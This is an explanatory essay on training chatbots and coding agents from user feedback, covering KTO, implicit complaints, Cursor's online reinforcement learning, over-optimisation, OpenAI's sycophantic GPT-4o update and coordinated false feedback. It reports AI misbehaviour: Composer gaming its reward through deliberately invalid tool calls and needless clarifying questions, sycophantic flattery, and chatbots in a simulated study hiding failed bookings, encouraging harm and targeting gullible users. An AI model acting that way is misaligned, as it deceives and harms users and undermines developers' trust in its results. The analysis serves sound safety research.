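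The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda_D=1$, a good response at the reference point has a loss of 0.5. If $r$ rises by 10, the loss falls to 0.27, but if $z_0$ also rises by 10, the loss returns to 0.5. A crude change that raises both equally therefore doesn't lower the loss, so the chatbot has to learn what sets the good responses apart.

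Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean generating many new responses, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each request in a small batch with the response to a different request, average $r$ over these pairs, and use zero if the average is negative.

Volunteered ratings are rarely balanced, so the researchers recommend choosing weights $\lambda_D$ for good examples and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones so that $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ falls between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 6,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, each thumbs-up would count 3.3 to 5 times as much as a thumbs-down. This stops the complaints from dominating training, but it doesn't correct response bias. If satisfied users stay silent more often after some kinds of answer than others, those answers will still be underrepresented among the thumbs-up, because every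 thumbs-up gets the same weight.

KTO works with little data. A model with 7 billion parameters did at least as well with KTO as with DPO, even after the researchers removed 90% of the good examples from KTO's training data. In another test, they kept only one response per request, which cut the data by 72%. The resulting model beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the two methods may be equally good. The labels in these tests came from comparisons, with winners counted as good and losers as bad, so they were probably cleaner than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users.

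KTO's loss also limits the damage from wrong labels. Its push on a response is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is largest when $r$ is at the reference point and shrinks as $r moves away in either direction. With $\beta=0.1$, a good response whose $r$ is 50 below the reference point gets less than 3% of the maximum push. DPO instead pushes hardest on the pairs that the chatbot gets most wrong. KTO's weaker push helps when the label is a mistake, but it may also make KTO slow to correct a fault that the chatbot has learned thoroughly and users have labeled correctly.

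### Complaints and corrections inside conversations

Users also give feedback in their next message, by repeating a request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something that was missing. This feedback is also voluntary, but users give it far more often than they press a button. Much of the research uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for sharing their logs.

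Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, classed 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat as new attempts that contained feedback, and 1.25% as praise. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a narrower definition and found that 17% of follow-up messages were negative, 1% were positive, and the rest contained no clear feedback on the previous response. In both papers, criticism was about 20 times as common as praise.

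Developers first have to find this feedback automatically, which is difficult. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and then asked GPT-4o-mini to do the same. The model found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Peng and colleagues had better results with a newer model. They checked a sample of its positive and negative labels and found that most were right.

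Many reactions are also ambiguous, so *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first asks a language model whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, thanks for the effort, settling for an answer and moving on without comment all count as unclear. It then asks the model to score the response 100, 80, 20 or 0, but only if the verdict is clear. Meta's heart model, by contrast, counts silence as a 0.

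### Turning follow-up messages into a reward model

Peng and colleagues sorted follow-up messages into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mild approval, because it suggests the user is building on the answer. After dropping the unclear middle level, they had 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

Their reward model estimates the chance that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and adds these chances up:

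$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

Here $x$ includes the conversation and the response. If the three chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This is the average label the model predicts, so a developer can interpret it on its own, unlike a Bradley-Terry score, and compare scores across different requests.

The larger of Peng and colleagues' two models, with 8 billion parameters, chose the better response 69.7% of the time in a test where style and length can mislead. None of the eight conventional reward models scored above 62.8%, although two had 70 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers, so the model learned not to reward length. On RewardBench, a more general test, the model scored 86.0%, well below the best conventional model's 95.1%.

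The reward model's judgment of refusals depended on a small part of the data. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers had a language model find such complaints and correct 572 labels, about 0.3% of the total. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred proper refusals 28.5% of the time, down from 90.4%, and preferred helpful answers to harmless requests 97.0% of the time, up from 72.0%. This suggests that it favoured answering almost everything.

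Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people test chatbots against each other, many users praised the chatbot to encourage it to break its safety rules.

Training on data from many users seems to help. Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the same number of examples came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues found that training a chatbot on conversations with 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users.

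### Whether training on complaints helps

A complaint is more informative than a thumbs-down because the user often explains what to change. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information improves training. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite responses that users had criticised, either using the complaint or from scratch. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the rewrites. For comparison, they also trained on rewrites of randomly chosen responses, and used KTO on the original responses with praise and criticism as labels.

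The table shows their results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random responses, rewritten from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
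| Criticised responses, rewritten from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised responses, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on WildBench it did worse than imitating the stronger model. One likely reason is that a complaint often adds a wish the first request didn't contain. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A chatbot trained to answer the first message with the vegan recipe learns to guess at unstated wishes. This can help with vague requests but does harm when the instructions are already clear.

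Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. By this measure, 47.9% of the feedback should. The rest could still help personalise answers for the users who gave it.

The researchers also argue that automatic judges have made feedback look less useful than it is. They planted four kinds of error, one at a time, in 500 good responses, then asked two models to revise the 2,000 faulty versions, with and without a simulated user's complaint. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error and asked a strong model to pick the better revision. For the larger model's revisions, it chose correctly 54.6% of the time, hardly better than chance.

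With real complaints, the larger model dealt with the problem 89% of the time when given the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model's rates were 53% and 26%. This evidence is weaker, because a revision written to satisfy a complaint will seem to satisfy it. The revisions were also judged by a language model, which agreed poorly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

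The study therefore shows that complaints help models repair individual responses and that automatic judges often miss the improvement. It didn't train a chatbot on complaints, so it doesn't show that doing so produces a better one. Automatic judges also produced the scores in the table above, so those scores may understate the benefit.

Jin and colleagues got large gains from training on complaints, but only after filtering. They had a small Llama model rewrite criticised responses and used DPO to make the rewrites more likely than the originals. A conventional reward model filtered out any rewrite that scored lower than the original, so in effect a model of general preferences determined which complaints were used. Filtering raised the gains from 2.5 to 23.4 points on requests from real users and from 3.3 to 17.7 points on standard tests.

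Much of the improvement came from rewriting the responses, even without the users' complaints. Before training, an automatic judge preferred the small model's responses to ChatGPT's originals 32.5% of the time. Training on rewrites made without the complaints raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites made with them raised it to 52.0%. The complaints thus account for less than a third of the gain. In a blind test, ten people preferred the final model to the untrained one about 73% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the version trained without the complaints.

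### Coding tools that learn from acceptance

Coding tools can collect feedback without relying on ratings or written comments. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps working. This feedback is a fairly direct kind of engagement, because accepting a suggestion puts it into the programmer's own work.

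Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how acceptance can teach the model when to suggest nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when the chance is above 25%. Cursor uses a more complicated reward that also depends on the size of the edit. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures mean that users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

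Developers also choose what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press the key within ten seconds. If a programmer spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion and then uses it, the system still records a rejection. This rule could teach the model to avoid suggestions that take time to check.

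The training method needs reactions to the current model, because reactions to an older one don't show how users would respond to what the current one writes. Cursor therefore releases an updated model and collects new data within two hours. At Meta, Nie and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning on conversations from the latest version led to 10.6% more use among active users than training on conversations from older versions.

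In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Because an agent carries out whole tasks, the company looks at what users do afterwards. The company can release an improved model as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company doesn't report margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better measure than whether the user accepts it at once, because the user has had time to find its faults.

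Composer learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, such as a broken command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

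Both exploits resemble non-response bias, except that the model in training controls which of its attempts get a rating. Clarifying questions cause opposite problems at Cursor and Meta because users seldom rate them, and the two systems score unrated responses differently. Meta's thumbs-up model treats a missing reaction as the worst outcome, so it favours long answers over questions. At Cursor, a question earned neither reward nor penalty, so the agent scored higher by asking one than by attempting an edit likely to fail. To value a question correctly, a developer would have to credit it for the work that follows, by checking whether the final edit lasts longer when the agent asks first.

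## When a model learns to win approval instead of helping

Invalid tool calls and premature goodbyes are easy to spot when someone reads the responses, but flattery is harder to catch because the users who would have to complain about it are pleased. A user might give a thumbs-up when a chatbot calls their weak business plan brilliant, but would reject the praise after showing the plan to a bank. This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy. Training on user feedback can produce it even if users favour flattery only slightly, because optimisation magnifies small biases.

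### How a slight preference grows

Ideal training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the price of drift. Suppose a user states a mistaken opinion, the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its responses, and the reward model gives agreeing responses 0.1 points more than the others. That gap is hard to see in the data, since it means that people choose the agreeing response 52.5% of the time. But with $\beta=0.05$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

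$$e^{0.1/0.05}=e^{2}\approx 7.4$$

The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 7.4 to 4, so the chatbot now agrees 65% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how biased comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lead to a biased reward model and then to a more agreeable chatbot. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that annotators often prefer sycophantic responses to correct ones, and argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. That is true of more data of the same kind, because another million comparisons would only measure the 52.5% more precisely. But comparisons by people who check the facts first might not have the same bias.

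### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much they could optimise a chatbot against a reward model before its real quality fell. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against one of these proxies and scored its responses with the gold model.

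As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the starting model. The gold scores then fit two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the chatbot writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $b$ means the proxy's errors outweigh the gains sooner.

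The gain peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. A developer who slightly overshoots the peak loses little, but can't tell from the proxy's score that the peak has passed.

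Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 responses per request, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. More training data raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing drift had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not produce a better chatbot for the same amount of drift, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

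The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy makes larger errors on the unusual responses that optimisation finds. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, optimisation would raise the gold score by less than the proxy's score, but would never lower it.

DPO and related methods have the same problem, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length didn't remove the problem.

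Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

This is because training resembles picking the best of many random draws, and the best draw improves slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million averages only 4.9. The formula also implies that ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

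In experiments where the number of comparisons, $M$, ranged from 600 to 300,000, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score for the smallest reward model. Plain $\log M$ explained almost as much, while growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%. The sharply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula.

Both teams used the gold model to label the training data, so the labels reflected the real goal, apart from random noise that Aouad and colleagues added in some tests. User feedback is a harder case because the labels can favour flattery. If they do, even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up perfectly would teach the chatbot to flatter.

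### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI had for some time trained the model on which ones they preferred. Early versions trained heavily on user signals did not score much better on science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

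For the April update, engineers built many versions and gave the best few to small groups of users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users in these A/B tests preferred the responses of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to continue conversations and praised users extravagantly.

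OpenAI released the update anyway, rolling it out on 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained about absurd flattery, such as ChatGPT saying that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. The update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely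 amplified the shift. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Changes that each look harmless can combine to make a model flatter users more. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering response, while a model trained on thumbs ratings adds 1 point, weighted at 0.2. Flattery then loses 0.1 points overall, and with $\beta=0.05$, training cuts its share of responses from 20% to 3%. If another change reduces the primary reward's penalty to 0.1 points, flattery instead gains 0.1 points overall, and training raises its share from 20% to 65%. Either change alone would have reduced the share below 20%.

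Accounts outside OpenAI's post-mortem differ on how much the thumbs ratings mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that a reward model trained on thumbs ratings was probably too easy to over-optimise. Fortune (2025) describes another possible cause, the system prompt. A user called Pliny compared two versions and found that the earlier one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the later one told it to avoid ungrounded flattery.

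The new thumbs reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those updates include the March version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe harm well beyond the few days when HH was in general use. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

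### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's A/B tests compared versions by thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and usage. The company had trained the new version, HH, partly on thumbs ratings, so better ratings were weak evidence that it was more helpful. Daily return visits were also higher for HH. They were not a direct training target, but people may return to a flattering chatbot for the same reason they give it a thumbs-up.

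None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some said the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the tone team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. By both accounts, OpenAI had a warning but gave more weight to its metrics.

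The complaints after release came from users who chose to speak up, so they don't show that most users disliked the update. Lambert raises the possibility that the updated model was a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, an average rating would have hidden the problem even without being used in training.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

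In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but didn't explain either change. It also said that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Daily returns had been misleading in April, so they can't measure long-term satisfaction by themselves.

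But commercial pressure favored a more validating model. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year's end. In a later memo, which Low (2025) quotes from the Wall Street Journal, Altman called for "better use of user signals".

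### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

An experiment published months before the GPT-4o update produced much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. They trained in repeated rounds with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, using new conversations each round. Most tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

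| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Supporting the wish | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Hiding the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
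| A user asks a political question | Agreeing | To endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The researchers also found them after training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. For the therapy chats, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, while the other users' notes implied independence. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not call the susceptible users gullible.

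Training rewards a model for targeting susceptible users because the model gains their approval without losing anyone else's. Suppose half of all users give good ratings and training raises the share to 90% among the susceptible 2%. The overall share rises from 50% to 50.8%, which looks like a small, ordinary improvement. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target, since the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation.

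The first of two protections the team tried was mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on these tests, even without the safety examples.

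The second protection was a filter: another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed it from the training data if the chatbot's behaviour seemed harmful. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

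In therapy and political chats, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot still learned to produce it. Training on the borderline conversations that passed the filter was enough to teach it this. A filter can therefore classify single conversations well and still fail to control what the model learns from the ones it lets through.

The experiment used only simulated users. The researchers chose situations in which they expected harmful responses and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward them, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice. They describe the advice scenario as unrealistic. Their argument holds if even a small share of real users reward harmful responses, and studies of real ratings suggest that some do.

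### How people rate flattering and disempowering replies

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot about personal conflicts. In two studies, those who used the sycophantic one rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

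In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related problems in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They studied three ways a conversation could disempower a user: distorting their beliefs, replacing their moral judgment, or taking over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

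Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Beliefs were at risk mostly because Claude validated what users already thought, such as a theory that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and rarely because it invented falsehoods.

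Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was the same across subjects, so the difference wasn't just due to people rating personal chats more generously than technical ones.

Ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments against their own values gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. They often expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted. But ratings stayed above average among users who had adopted false beliefs, probably because most of them still held those beliefs.

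Users volunteered these ratings for whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. People who ask for validation may also give higher ratings in general. The experiments on personal conflicts are better evidence that sycophancy itself raises ratings, while Anthropic's data show that the pattern appears in ordinary use.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its own reward models would favour disempowering replies. The researchers wrote 360 requests designed to invite such replies, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and let the reward model pick the best. The share of disempowering picks changed little as the reward model chose from more responses. Training the reward model to value helpful, honest and harmless responses seems to have kept it from favouring disempowering replies as strongly as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest,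 but it didn't teach the model to avoid them.

### Smaller weights and firm limits

The simplest remedy is to give user feedback a small weight. How small depends on $\beta$, the penalty on drift, because the effect on training depends on the weighted bias divided by $\beta$. A bias of 1 point with a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a bias of 0.1 points with full weight, which in the earlier example was enough to raise agreement from 20% to 65%.

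Real results also suggest that reducing the weight on user feedback doesn't reduce its side effects proportionally. When Meta trained on hearts, cutting their weight from 0.3 to 0.1 preserved about a third of the gain in hearts but over 60% of the rise in responses containing "bye". In the therapy experiment, user ratings caused harm even when they were only a quarter of the training data. The rest were safety examples from other kinds of conversation, which may be why they gave so little protection.

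Another remedy is to maximise approval only among chatbots that stay helpful enough:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{user}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}]\ge c$$

Here $c$ is the minimum acceptable helpfulness. This works like a weighted sum, except that training raises the weight on helpfulness whenever the chatbot falls below the minimum, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance. A new source of approval also can't gradually outweigh the old standard.

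A chatbot can meet a limit on average harm by treating 98% of users well and the rest badly, so the limit has to apply to each conversation. The filter that Williams and colleagues tested applied such a limit, but it worked only as well as the model judging the conversations. Anthropic's reward model would also be a poor judge of disempowerment, since disempowerment had almost no effect on its scores.

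*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a narrower limit, under which training must not make the chatbot agree with users more than it did before. Among the chatbots that meet this limit, the method picks the one closest to the result of ordinary training. In the example with the mistaken opinion, this would return agreement to 20%, which amounts to taking 0.1 points off every agreeing response. The other benefits of training would remain. However, the rule could also stop a chatbot from learning to agree more often with users who are right, and it wouldn't catch flattery that involves no opinion, such as praise for a poem.

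### Asking after the consequences

Liang and colleagues found in their shopping experiment that users can judge some advice better once they know how it turned out. Anthropic's data fit this, since ratings were low where users had acted on advice and regretted it.

Delaying ratings helps only if users find out what went wrong before they give them. Someone who buys the wrong television will notice, but a user whose conspiracy theory was confirmed by a chatbot may be just as grateful a month later. Later ratings therefore can't replace fact-checking when the problem is a false belief.

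Collecting ratings later also gives a chatbot a new way to earn approval, by influencing what the user does before rating it. In the advice scenario, simulated users who tried something harmful and enjoyed it gave better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to steer them towards trying it. Williams and colleagues didn't find significantly more harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps than with one or two, but training was unstable, so this is weak reassurance.

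Cursor retrains within hours on users' reactions to its current model, but it takes longer to find out whether career advice was good. A developer could use quick signals for faults that appear immediately, such as code that doesn't run, and use surveys sent later for personal and financial advice. These surveys should go to a random sample that includes people who have stopped using the chatbot.

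### Using feedback to find faults

A developer can also use feedback to find problems without rewarding the chatbot for approval. Reviewers would read a sample of complaints, decide which are justified, and write new tests or training examples for those faults. Complaints are more informative than praise because, as OpenAI observed, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean the answer was good or that it was flattering.

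Feedback is also a better measure when nobody has trained on it, as with the ten chatbot versions that Meta compared using its heart model. OpenAI trained its April update on thumbs ratings, and ratings of the same kind then helped the update pass its A/B test. After the release, user feedback and other early signs still revealed the problem within two days.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that training should rely on negative constraints instead of positive preferences. But complaints can't simply replace praise as a reward. In the booking experiment, simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted an error, so it learned to hide errors. A person can guard against this by checking whether a complaint is justified before the chatbot learns from it.

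Users don't complain about faults they like, so reviewers also need to read conversations that got a thumbs-up, especially those about health, money and relationships. If a chatbot misbehaves in 2% of conversations about personal problems, a random sample of 150 such conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If only one conversation in a hundred is about personal problems, reviewers would need a random sample of about 15,000 from all conversations to have the same chance.

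Reviewers can search more efficiently by writing pairs of requests that differ only in what the user reveals about themselves. Williams and colleagues gave their trained chatbot nearly identical requests from two users, one described as independent and the other as easily led, and its advice clearly differed. A developer could run thousands of such pairs before each release instead of waiting for a vulnerable user to complain.

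## Coordinated voting and false feedback

A chatbot in training can exploit feedback that its users give honestly. People can also give false feedback to bury a rival's video, promote a product or change what a chatbot tells others. How much harm they can do depends on whether the user or the platform decides when feedback is given. Anyone can press a thumbs-down or report button at any time and from several accounts, whereas a randomly placed survey reaches only the users the platform picks.

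### How many accounts an attack needs

Suppose a million honest people watch a video and 60% of them like it. An attacker wants to push the measured share down to 50%.

If 0.2% of 1 million viewers leave a rating, whatever their opinion, the platform receives 2,000 ratings, of which 1,200 are positive. To lower the positive share from 60% to 50%, an attacker needs 400 accounts, each used to give one thumbs-down.

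Suppose the platform instead surveys a random 2% of viewers, and 2% of those answer. It receives 400 answers, 240 of them positive. An attacker could bring the positive share down to 50% with 80 false answers, but only one in 50 of the attacker's accounts gets the question, so the attacker needs about 4,000 accounts that watch the video.

In general, the number of accounts needed is

$$A=V\,r\left(\frac{p}{p'}-1\right)$$

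where $V$ is the number of honest viewers, $r$ is the share who respond when they have the chance, $p$ is the true share of positive opinions and $p'$ is the share the attacker wants. The percentage of viewers surveyed doesn't appear, because asking fewer people thins out honest and false answers equally. The survey is harder to rig in this example because 2% of people answer when asked, while only 0.2% volunteer. With a response rate of 20%, the attacker would need 40,000 accounts.

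Low response rates therefore help attackers, who answer whenever they can. The 4,000 accounts are 0.4% of viewers but supply a sixth of the answers. Propensity weighting can make this worse if the fake accounts resemble users who rarely respond, though capping the weights limits this effect.

Random placement offers less protection against someone with very many accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, reports that TikTok removed more than 14 million fake accounts and blocked the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts. These figures don't show how many fake accounts remained or what their owners wanted, but an attack with 4,000 accounts would be small by comparison.

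Items with few answers are also vulnerable. If only 1,000 honest people watch a video, the platform in the example can expect 0.4 honest answers. An attacker with 50 accounts has a 64% chance of getting the survey on at least one, and that account's answer may be the only one. A survey-prediction model reduces this risk by learning from answers about many similar videos. But enough false answers about one creator could lower the predictions for all of that creator's videos, including videos nobody was asked about.

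Cunningham and colleagues warn that people can manipulate engagement and user controls, but give no example of an attack on a survey. Such attacks may be rare, or platforms may not have disclosed them.

### Reports and mutes as weapons

There is better evidence that people misuse reports and other controls. In 2021 Meta took down a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other government critics to get them removed from Facebook. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), the network sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against its targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts, so searching for fake accounts would have missed much of it. *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment* (Bradbury, 2026) describes scammers who file false copyright complaints and then charge the victim to withdraw them.

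On Twitter, coordinated groups could reduce an account's standing without getting it suspended. NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes how they could lower its reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it together. The entry dates this to March and April 2023 but gives no figures for the accounts involved or the reach their targets lost. Twitter disputed that this was a vulnerability, saying it had deliberately let negative reactions affect ranking. A group that agrees to mute a journalist can produce the same data as many people independently muting a spammer.

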